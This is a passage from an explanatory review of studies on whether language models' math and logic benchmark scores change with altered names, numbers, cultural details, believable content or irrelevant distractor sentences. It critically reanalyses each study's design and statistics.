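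The re-run also varied the prompt. GSM-Symbolic puts eight solved examples before each question. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in four other styles: plain prose, prose under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution", and two kinds of Python function, for which a separate program did the calculations. For five of the eight models, the drop from the original questions to the generated versions wasn't significant in any of the four styles. Gemma-2-9b is the most convincing case. With the headings, it scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the generated versions, so it could solve the new versions almost as well as the originals. Its earlier deficit depended on combining new questions with the standard prompt, which is common in the GSM8K literature. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the model had learned patterns from its training data, though they can't rule out an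 extreme sensitivity to format.

The other four cases are less clear. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell to 21.0% and 16.6% with the plain-prose examples, partly because it often returned nothing, and this left little room for a further drop. Gemma-7b-it still lost 6.4 points with one of the Python prompts (p = 0.066).

Phi-2, the only model whose drop was still significant after correction for multiple tests, lost 20.3 points with the standard prompt and 17.0 with the headings. With the Python prompts, it gained 3.6 points in one style and lost 2.2 in the other, and neither change was significant. It could evidently set up the new problems but had trouble calculating the results. It also left many questions unanswered, but only with the standard prompt. These difficulties are hardly the failure to reason that the GSM-Symbolic results were meant to show.

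Some of the original results may also be copying errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the same average (25.6%) and standard deviation (3.25) on the generated questions for Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it, although the two models have very different scores on GSM8K. In the re-run, Gemma-7b scored 47.7% and Gemma-7b-it scored 22.8%, and Gemma-7b's apparent drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. Llama3-8b also has the same figures as its instruction-tuned version, and its apparent gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6 in the re-run.

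None of this is evidence against the finding that changing only the names matters little. Długosz and colleagues always changed names and numbers together, so the effect of names alone had to be tested separately.

### Names and numbers in nine languages

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *MGSM-Pro*. They started from MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in several languages, and made templates for 248 of them in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. A language model marked the slots in each translation, and native speakers had to correct fewer than 10% of the templates in Chinese, French and Japanese but around 70% in the five African languages. The native speakers also supplied names that people use in each place, such as Zainabu instead of Carla in Swahili.

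Each template produced five versions with new names, five with new numbers and five with both. The models answered without solved examples and with their extended reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. The table shows the average accuracy over the nine languages for eight of the 18 models.

| Model | Original (%) | New names (%) | New numbers (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
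| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4 | 84.7 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.2 | 79.9 | 74.5 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0 | 59.7 | 39.1 | 39.4 |

New names lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points across the 17 models with a names-only result, although five of them improved. The last two columns differ only in whether the names also changed, so they provide a second estimate, which is also an average drop of 0.3 points. New numbers lowered accuracy by at least 3.3 points for every model, and by almost 23 points for Gemma 2 27B.

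Gemma 2 27B is also the only model whose accuracy seems to have dropped sharply with new names. It fell from 90.3% to 80.5% in English and from 84.7% to 68.1% in French. But it rose 5.8 points in Chinese, and when the numbers in the problems had already been changed, new names lowered accuracy by less than two points in both English and French. A real difficulty with names should have a more consistent effect. The model dates from 2024, and none of the newer models shows a similar pattern.

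The effect differed slightly between languages. The median model lost 1.6 points in English, 1.7 in French and 2.3 in Japanese, but gained 1.3 in both Chinese and Amharic. With new names, 16 of the 17 models did worse in Japanese, while 14 did better in Chinese. When nearly all models move the same way, the cause is probably in the questions. Each question counts for 0.4 points, so changes this size could come from half a dozen templates becoming clearer or more awkward. The Japanese results are evidence against crediting the gain in Chinese to local names. Local names replaced English ones in both languages (the older Chinese translations mostly spell the English names phonetically), but scores fell in Japanese.

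New numbers seem to lower accuracy mainly by causing arithmetic errors. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 83.1% when the numbers changed. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify this model's mistakes on the questions with new numbers. It labeled arithmetic errors in 14.8% of the English questions, logical errors in 4.8% and misunderstandings of the language in 0.8% (one answer can contain several kinds). In Twi, it labeled misunderstandings in 39.2% of the questions and arithmetic errors in 10.8%. Two people checked its classifications in Chinese and two checked them in Yoruba, and they agreed with more than 90% of them.

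Newer models calculate more reliably. In English, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points when the numbers were changed, compared with 13.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that can reason at length before answering, or use a calculator, would probably lose even less.

### Moving a problem to another country

In the main study of countries, *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, foods, currencies and other cultural details in the GSM8K test questions with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname. They kept the numbers the same and the questions in English. They wanted one country per continent and mainly looked for poor countries that the training data might cover thinly.

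GPT-4o first replaced each cultural detail with a slot. It found none in 121 of the 1,319 questions, which left 1,198. The details fell into 54 types. Personal names appeared in 87% of the questions, currency signs in 32% and foods in 11%. Karim and colleagues then compiled a list of local substitutes for each country by hand, and a program filled the slots, using the same substitute wherever a name or item recurred in a question. The 54 types include cities and villages but not countries, so the study provides little evidence about the simplest case, where a question names a country directly, as in "a baker in Kenya".

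Fourteen models, mostly from 2024, answered each question three times at their default settings. A question counted as correct only if all three answers were right. The table shows how far accuracy fell for all the models together and for four of them.

| Country | Average of 14 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Saba | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
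| Moldova | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Pakistan | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Solomon Islands | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Somalia | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Suriname | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Accuracy dropped in all 84 combinations of model and country. Karim and colleagues give the range of drops as 0.3% to 5.9%, which leaves out Phi-3 Medium's 6.3-point drop on the Solomon Islands version. Under McNemar's test, the drops were clearly significant in most countries for Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, but generally not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Mistral Saba.

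The strict scoring makes the drops look larger than a user would notice. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly falls from 95% to 93% on every question. Its chance of being right three times in a row falls from 86% to 80%, so a two-point loss becomes a loss of more than five points. The exaggeration is smaller in practice because a model gets many questions right every time, but it works in the same direction for every question the model answers inconsistently.

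A more serious problem is how much the text changed. In an example from Karim and colleagues, Lisa sells three and a half boxes of chocolate bars and Peter sells four and a half. Together they sell 64 bars, so each box holds 8. In the Pakistani version, Lisa becomes Momna Janjua and Peter becomes Yusra Shah, so both gain a surname. The chocolate bars become sai bhaji, a dish of spinach and lentils, and the question now asks how many sai bhaji are in a box. The question grows from 42 words to 46, of which 16 are new. Yusra is normally a woman's name. That does no harm here, but the study used a single list for all personal names, so in other questions a "he" could easily end up with a woman's name.

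This is a large-scale example of changing several things at once. A control version could change the names, length and goods without changing the country, for example by having Lisa become Lisa Jenkins and sell jars of honey. Without such a control, nobody can tell how much of a two-point drop comes from the Pakistani setting. The results from *MGSM-Pro* suggest that it may not be much. Replacing English names with other English names in that study lowered the median model's accuracy by 1.6 points, without any change of culture and without the strict scoring.

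The checks on the questions are inconclusive because the formal one covered only whether GPT-4o had found the right words to replace, not whether the new question made sense. In that check, two of the researchers reviewed GPT-4o's first attempt at 130 questions. One found that it had marked every cultural detail correctly in 73.8% of them, and the other found 79.2%. They then refined the instructions, had GPT-4o recheck the whole set and inspected it by hand, so the finished versions should be much better than these figures suggest.

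Some substitutions evidently changed the problem itself. Karim and colleagues report that models often miscalculated when a family term such as the Pakistani "jija" replaced "wife", and they attribute this to difficulty with non-Western family structures. But "jija" is Urdu for a sister's husband, so the substitution turns a problem about a married couple's budget into one about a person and a brother-in-law. A model that treats them as separate households may be reading the problem correctly.

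Broken questions can't explain all of the drop in accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost at most 1.1 points, or 13 questions, so few of the new versions can have been impossible to solve, yet Llama 3.1 8B lost up to 71 questions net. Weaker models had more trouble with the adapted text, either because of its cultural content or because it was longer and stranger.

### Unfamiliar words, tokens and training data

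Karim and colleagues used a language model to sort 18,887 errors into types, and checked 50 of its decisions by hand. Mistakes in mathematical reasoning made up 54.7% and calculation errors 34.5%. Only 4.5% involved family relationships and 4.0% units or currencies. They take this to mean that an unfamiliar culture disrupts reasoning in general, not just the understanding of particular words.

The tally can't support that, because it includes errors on the original GSM8K questions and on questions that a model got wrong in every version. The average error rate was about 13% on the originals and 15% on the adapted versions, so roughly six out of seven errors on the adapted versions would have been expected without the adaptation. Analyzing the questions that a model got right in the original but wrong in the adapted version would have been much more informative.

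Individual cases offer some support for the idea that unfamiliar words cause errors. Some models treated 0.1 Haitian gourdes as 1 gourde but handled 0.1 dollars correctly. Karim and colleagues suggest that, because of inflation, people rarely write amounts in gourdes with decimals. If so, the unlikely price causes the difficulty as much as the unfamiliar currency does. A test could separate the two by also using realistic prices in gourdes, but that would change the numbers in the problem.

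Tokenisation is another possible explanation. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a rare name often takes more tokens than a common one. In the study's example, Amalia, Megan and Dior become Aleskandra, Nicolae and Albert in the Moldovan version, and the question grows from 104 tokens to 109. But it also grows from 452 characters to 477, so the average token covers slightly more text than before (4.4 characters, up from 4.3). The Moldovan version therefore has more tokens because it is longer, not because it is tokenised less efficiently. Karim and colleagues say that their experiment can't establish a causal link, and they didn't compare questions that gained many tokens with questions that gained few.

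The evidence that regional training data helps comes from Mistral Saba, which its developer trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia. It got 3 fewer of the 1,198 questions right on the Pakistani version than on the original, a loss of 0.3 points, while several larger models lost more than two points. Karim and colleagues conclude that cultural familiarity can improve mathematical performance. But Mistral Saba lost only 4 questions on the Haitian version, where its training should have given it no advantage, so it seems to be stable regardless of the country. To show that regional data made the difference, an experiment would need to compare two models that differed only in that data and find a larger gap between them on the Pakistani version than on the Haitian one.

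These drops could also occur because the models were trained on the original GSM8K questions. The questions have been public since 2021, and a model trained on them may do a little better on the exact text than on any altered version, whatever country the new names come from. This would explain why accuracy fell for all six countries, and why it also fell slightly when English names replaced other English names. The study didn't test this explanation either. A test would require new problems that no model could have been trained on, with the American and Pakistani versions written at the same time.

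## Does it matter whether the content is familiar or believable?

Changing what a logic or probability puzzle is about can shift accuracy by tens of percentage points, far more than changing names does in arithmetic. A detail can make the puzzle resemble a well-known one, so that the model recalls the published answer, or it can make a conclusion sound true or false based on what the model has learned, whether or not it follows from the premises. On simple syllogisms, believability hardly affected the best models of 2025. Models showed large gaps on other tests, but some of these probably come from further differences between the versions.

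### The Linda problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined antinuclear demonstrations. Readers have to decide whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

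People tend to choose the second option because it fits the description. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and 80% of bank tellers like her are active feminists, she has a 4% chance of being both. A combination can't be more likely than either of its parts, and judging it to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. Many texts discuss the Linda problem, so a model could recall the answer and still fail to apply the rule to a new case.

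Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested this on models that are now outdated. They define "token bias" as a predictable shift in a model's answers when certain words change but the logic stays the same. They gave nine models 500 new conjunction problems, each preceded by a worked example. The example was either the Linda problem or a similar one about a man called Bob, while the question the model had to answer stayed the same. In the table, "lost" is the number of problems a model solved after the Linda example but not after the Bob example, and "gained" is the reverse.

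| Model | Direct answer: lost | Direct answer: gained | Step by step: lost | Step by step: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | 64 | 22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | 109 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | 151 | 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62 | 48 | 111 | 43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 | 243 | 15 |
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | 275 | 34 |

The Bob example significantly lowered accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt (McNemar's test). Mistral Large's accuracy fell 54 points when it answered directly. GPT-4o showed no effect in that condition and answered four more problems correctly overall. But its accuracy fell 8.4 points (z ≈ −4.5) when it was prompted to think step by step, so reasoning before answering doesn't reliably prevent such an effect.

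These results don't show that the name caused the drop, because the Bob example changes much more than the name. Bob is a 29-year-old environmentalist, and the options concern a job at a renewable energy company and membership of an advocacy group. The correct answer also comes second in the Bob example, whereas it comes first in the Linda example. In Jiang and colleagues' description of their 500 problems, four of the five types put the correct answer first. A model that copied the position of the example's answer would therefore do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example. A fairer test would change only the name, from "Linda" to "Bob".

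A famous name can also lower accuracy. Jiang and colleagues wrote 100 problems about celebrities. One offers two predictions: Taylor Swift's first show will flop, or it will flop but the tour will still sell over a million tickets. When GPT-4o answered directly, replacing the celebrity with an unknown person helped it on 19 problems and hurt it on 3. The paper's table shows a significant effect in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt, although the paper reports one in every case.

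### Recall in newer models

A model can still do far better on a classic puzzle than on a new version of it. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. It answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 trials and an edited version correctly in none of 500. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95%.

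Running one prompt 500 times measures sampling noise precisely but tests only one item. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and ran each 500 times. Jev was always right on 11 of them, always wrong on nine and wrong in 54% of responses overall. Since it also solved 11 unfamiliar scenarios every time, its perfect score on the original is weak evidence of recall. If the original and the edited version were drawn at random from scenarios like these, there would be about an 11% chance (11/30 × 9/30) that Jev would always be right on the first and always wrong on the second.

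Accuracy also depended on the order of the options. On the new scenarios, it averaged 40% when the combination came first and 52% when it came second, and in two scenarios reversing the order switched accuracy between 0% and 100%. Jev also solved every version of three trick questions adapted from another test, so its success doesn't always depend on familiar text.

Recall is easier to detect when it leads to a wrong answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses a version of the Linda problem that adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. The second is certain from the description, so the question is trivial, but a model that recalls the famous answer, "bank teller", will get it wrong. The paper presents a reply from o1, an early OpenAI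 reasoning model, as an example of the original puzzle corrupting a model's reasoning. One reply shows only that this can happen, but the design is better than a simple rewrite because recall and reasoning lead to different answers.

### Conclusions that sound true or false

Content can also mislead a model when the problem is not a famous puzzle. In 400 of their new problems, Jiang and colleagues replaced the second event with one unrelated to the description. One problem describes Kai as a community leader who wants to preserve his cultural heritage. The shorter option says he is a law enforcement worker, and the longer one adds that he joins cultural preservation organizations or, in the changed version, that he learns to play the ukulele. The shorter option is always correct. With no worked example, GPT-4o solved 360 problems it had previously missed when the second event became irrelevant,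 and missed 5 it had previously solved. With three worked examples, the result changed on only one problem, because the model already solved almost all of them.

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example:

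- All mammals walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore whales walk.

The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. But the first premise is false, and so is the conclusion. Belief bias is the tendency to reject a valid argument because its conclusion is unbelievable, or to accept an invalid one because its conclusion is believable. For example, roses are flowers, but that doesn't follow from the premises that flowers need water and roses need water.

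Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues compared people with earlier language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024 under a slightly different title). On simple inferences, people and models were both accurate, and content made little difference. On syllogisms, both did significantly better when the content supported the logically correct answer.

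Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, which all scored at least 99% overall.

The larger gaps are hard to interpret. Half the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues count their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply the following numbers:

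| | Believable | Unbelievable or invented |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 18 | 58 |
| **Invalid** | 20 | 64 |

A model that answered "invalid" every time, without reading the question, would score 64/82 (78%) where logic and belief agree and 20/78 (26%) where they conflict. It would have a gap of 52 points and no beliefs at all. More generally, if a model accepts a fraction *h* of the valid syllogisms and a fraction *f* of the invalid ones regardless of content, its expected gap is

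[18*h* + 64(1 − *f*)] / 82 − [58*h* + 20(1 − *f*)] / 78

The precision and recall figures that Poddar and colleagues report are enough to work out *h* and *f* for each model.

| Model | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected without belief bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.9 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −25 |

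Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, which explains nearly all of its gap. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments, and it tended to favor believable conclusions despite its negative gap. Across all 14 models, the expected gap averages about 7 points, which leaves only 4 of the 10.8 points for belief bias. This remainder understates the effect on ordinary syllogisms because conclusions with invented words can't be believable or unbelievable.

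Small models still have trouble separating content from logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes a system for a research competition on this problem, found a strong content effect in Qwen 3 4B. The paper also warns that the competition's data and metrics may not reliably distinguish a content effect from statistical noise.

### The Wason selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced a card selection task in 1966. In its abstract form, four cards show an odd number, an even number, an uppercase letter and a lowercase letter. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other. The correct choices are the odd number and the lowercase letter, because only those cards could combine an odd number with a lowercase letter. Fewer than 10% of people get this right. Many turn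 over the uppercase letter, although nothing on its other side could break the rule.

People do better when the rule is realistic, such as "a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled." To test that rule, people should check the case with blood and the case without gloves. Lampinen and colleagues found that content had a large effect on how both people and models did on this task.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 80 problems with rules about obligations or prohibitions and 80 with arbitrary rules. The table shows accuracy for five of the models when prompted without worked examples.

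| Model | Obligation or prohibition (%) | Arbitrary rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |

The first three are reasoning models, so reasoning at length didn't remove the difference. All nine models did better on obligations and prohibitions, with and without worked examples. Abe and colleagues conclude that models, like people, reason better about such rules.

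Some of the gap may come from an ambiguity in the arbitrary problems. In the prompt that Abe and colleagues print, the rule is that a spiral has a primary color on the opposite side, and the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The answer key requires turning over the spiral and green cards. But the prompt doesn't specify that each card has a symbol on one side and a color on the other. If the triangle had a spiral behind it, the rule would be broken, so a careful reader should turn over the triangle too. If the rule were instead that a spiral does *not* have a primary color on the opposite side, a spiral behind the triangle wouldn't break it, because a triangle isn't a primary color.

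gpt-oss-120b's errors fit this reading. It turned over the card corresponding to the triangle for 40% of the arbitrary rules without a negation, and for none of those with a negation only in the second half. It also nearly always chose the two cards in the answer key. Realistic rules avoid the problem because everyone knows that a card with weather on one side won't also have weather on the other. Repeating the test with one extra sentence describing the cards would show how much of the 30-point gap remains.

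Weaker models also made the classic mistake of choosing a card that matches the rule instead of one that could disprove it. When the rule was that a card with a multiple of 3 has a musical instrument on the other side, Gemma 3 27B turned over the 9 and the violin. The correct cards were the 9 and the bicycle.

### Plausible and implausible sentences

Believability also affects how models work out who did what in a sentence. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested this in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, using sentences with clauses nested inside each other. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause and describes a plausible event. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same structure but swaps the two people's jobs. They wrote 360 such sentences, half of them implausible, with one to six nested clauses, and asked 9,720 questions about them.

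Three models answered both with and without extended thinking (for DeepSeek, R1 answered with it and V3 without). Without extended thinking, plausibility changed accuracy by less than 5 points on easy questions, such as "What did the mailman do?", about sentences with one nested clause. The table shows accuracy on easy questions about sentences with six nested clauses.

| Model | No thinking: plausible (%) | No thinking: implausible (%) | Thinking: plausible (%) | Thinking: implausible (%) |
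|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6 | 32.7 | 79.1 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 45.6 | 20.1 | 89.5 | 68.8 |

Thinking reduced Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3, but DeepSeek's only from 26 to 21. On medium-difficulty questions about the same sentences, thinking improved accuracy but widened the gap for all three models. Claude went from scoring 2 points higher on the implausible sentences to scoring 13 points higher on the plausible ones.

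Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude without thinking, but this fits poorly with their detailed results, in which its gap was below 10 points in 14 of the 18 combinations of depth and difficulty. The effect was strong on easy questions about deeply nested sentences and weak elsewhere. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, the models did slightly better with implausible sentences (20.4% against 14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models away from the actual chain of events.

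The two sets of sentences also differ in more than plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones, mostly with short verbs such as "saw" and "chased". A program built the implausible ones by swapping characteristic actions between subjects, which produced strings like "orbited cycled around blared the siren at whistled". It's hard to see where one verb phrase ends and the next begins, and this would be true even if the subjects suited the verbs. Madhusudan and colleagues reasonably argue that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, but that doesn't justify the longer verb phrases. A much better control would use the same verbs with their usual subjects.

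### When is background knowledge an error?

The conclusion of the argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore, whales walk" follows from its premises, even though it is false. A model asked only whether the conclusion follows should therefore ignore what it knows about whales. If the question is whether whales walk, the model should use that knowledge instead of trusting the premise that all mammals walk. The knowledge can also help a reader evaluate the argument, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise.

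The scoring therefore has to match the question the models were asked. Poddar and colleagues told the models to judge whether each conclusion followed, then scored the same answers again by whether the conclusion was believable. The best models scored about 52% on this second measure. A model that judged validity perfectly would score 51%, because validity and believability agree in 82 of the 160 syllogisms. The paper interprets the low score as difficulty judging plausibility, but it shows that these models followed the instructions.

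Everyday questions rarely state everything the answer depends on. To calculate Watson's pay for April, you have to know how long April is. A model that ignored such knowledge might do better on syllogisms about whales but worse on most questions people ask. An experimenter who wants to test logic alone should say so in the prompt. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese benchmark of syllogisms that conflict with common beliefs, includes a prompt with a warning about the conflict and an instruction to focus strictly on the logic.

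Another approach is to remove the content before judging the argument. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) converts each syllogism into an abstract structure and reports that this substantially reduces content effects. The method suits questions about validity, but it would remove the information needed to answer a factual question, such as whether whales walk.

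## What happens when an unneeded sentence is added?

An unneeded sentence or short passage can lower accuracy by ten points or more, far more than fluently rewording the problem or changing a name usually does. The loss depends on the problem and on what the added text describes. By 2025, leading models handled simple distractors in grade-school arithmetic well. But in a 2026 test on graduate economics, 37 of 38 models did worse when the problems contained an irrelevant passage.

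The early evidence comes from models that are now outdated. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues created GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell sharply, even on problems the models had solved without the extra sentence, according to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025). Worked examples that also contained irrelevant information made the models more robust. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested clauses like the one about the smaller kiwis and reported falls in accuracy of up to 65%.

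### A red herring in graduate economics

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested newer models on much harder problems. The benchmark, GERB, consists of 60 graduate microeconomics problems on subjects such as monopoly, bargaining and labor supply, each with one correct answer and a worked solution. A second version of each problem adds a distractor passage, called the red herring. Akimitsu gave both versions with and without the request "Provide a complete explanation," a factorial design with four prompts per problem. The 38 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered each prompt five times in separate calls, producing 45,402 usable answers.

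| | Accuracy without the red herring (%) | Accuracy with the red herring (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request to explain | 55.2 | 43.6 | 11.6 |
| Request to explain | 62.2 | 49.1 | 13.1 |

Over both rows, the estimated loss is 12.3 points (95% interval 7.6 to 17.6), or about a fifth of the models' correct answers. The largest loss for any model was 27.3 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4 improved, by 0.2 points. A model's loss did not correlate with its accuracy on the clean problems.

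Marking errors are unlikely to explain the result. A language model marked most of the answers, and a second model agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. On the 7,434 answers that a fixed rule could mark, the loss was larger, at 21.0 points.

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points but didn't reduce the loss from the red herring. That loss was 1.4 points larger with the request, a difference well within the margin of error. This is a fairly weak test of whether writing out the steps makes a model less likely to be misled by an irrelevant passage, because the models explained 58% of their answers without being asked and 93% when asked.

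Akimitsu also compared models according to whether they produce a separate stream of reasoning before the visible answer.

| Type of model | Number of models | Without the red herring (%) | With the red herring (%) | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but off by default | 16 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 23% |
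| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 31% |

The differences in points lost are not significant (p = 0.67), but this doesn't rule out some protection from reasoning ability, so Akimitsu's conclusion that it confers none is too strong. The data are compatible with models without a reasoning mode losing anywhere from 8.5 points more than the default reasoners to 3.3 points less. As a share of their correct answers (last column, calculated from the accuracies), the default reasoners lost about a sixth and the models without a reasoning mode nearly a third. The groups also contain different models, so the comparison can't show how switching reasoning on or off would affect a single model.

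A bigger limitation is that a red herring changes both the content and the length of a problem, and GERB has no version with a neutral passage of equal length to separate the two effects. The median problem has 226 words, and the median red herring adds 37. Suppose that adding 37 neutral words, such as the history of the firm's headquarters in a problem about a monopolist, lowered accuracy by 4 points. Then only about 8 points of the 12.3-point drop would be due to the red herring's misleading content, and the rest would come from the longer text or the interruption.

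Outsiders also can't easily check that every red herring is irrelevant, because Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data. In economics, a remark about a tax or a rival firm could reasonably change how a reader sets up the problem. Akimitsu uses the loss to distinguish problem-solving from the recall of familiar patterns, but the loss alone isn't enough to do this. A student who understands the material might be misled too, and the study has no human comparison group.

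### Distractors that resemble the needed quantities

Some irrelevant sentences do much more harm than others. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) compared three types by adding them to Bangla arithmetic problems from MGSM, the collection behind *MGSM-Pro*, and MSVAMP, a larger set of simple word problems. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the added sentences didn't change the answers. The researchers kept more than 98% of the altered versions, so the three types can be compared on nearly the same problems.

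The table illustrates each type with the baker's question and gives error rates for the strongest and weakest models.

| Type of distractor | Example | Qwen 3 8B: errors (%) | Qwen 2.5 3B: errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.5 | 49.4 |
| Someone else's quantity | The bakery next door has 40 rolls. | 46 | 94 |
| Another property of the same things | Each tray weighs 2 kilograms. | 24 | 81 |
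| An event with no effect | A customer ordered 10 rolls but canceled the order. | 27 | 86 |

(Al Nazi and colleagues report only the range of error rates for each type, such as 46% to 94%. Assigning the two ends to these models is an inference, but a safe one. The three low figures average 32.3% and the three high ones 87.0%, which almost exactly match the two models' overall error rates on the altered problems.)

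For Qwen 3 8B, distractors that gave someone else's quantity raised the error rate by almost 30 points, while each of the other types raised it by less than 10. The altered problems contain 2.7 distractors on average, so these figures don't measure the effect of a single added sentence. The models are also small (3 to 12 billion parameters) and were tested in a language that their training data probably covers less well than English.

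| Model | MGSM: original (%) | MGSM: with distractors (%) | MSVAMP: original (%) | MSVAMP: with distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4 | 13.7 | 53.7 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.8 | 26.3 | 60.7 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | 82.8 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 |

The two reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points, compared with about 23 for Gemma 3 12B and as many as 41 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Reasoning may have helped, but the models also differ in age and training. Some of the reasoning models' losses may come from a length limit. With distractors, their average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens to about 3,600, and the researchers cut answers off at 7,168 tokens.

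Al Nazi and colleagues give an example in which Qwen 3 8B reached that limit without answering. The question asks how far a man named Pancho walks in a week, and the distractors state how long his walks take. But the Bangla text also contradicts itself, saying that Pancho walks 20 miles a day, yet "except for weekends" he walks 10. The model's reasoning mostly keeps returning to this contradiction, which has nothing to do with the added times.

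### Simple and misleading distractors

Stronger models handle the older arithmetic distractors well. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the hardest kind of GSM-IC problem. In these problems, the irrelevant sentence shares the question's topic, involves people in similar roles and contains a plausible number. Accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

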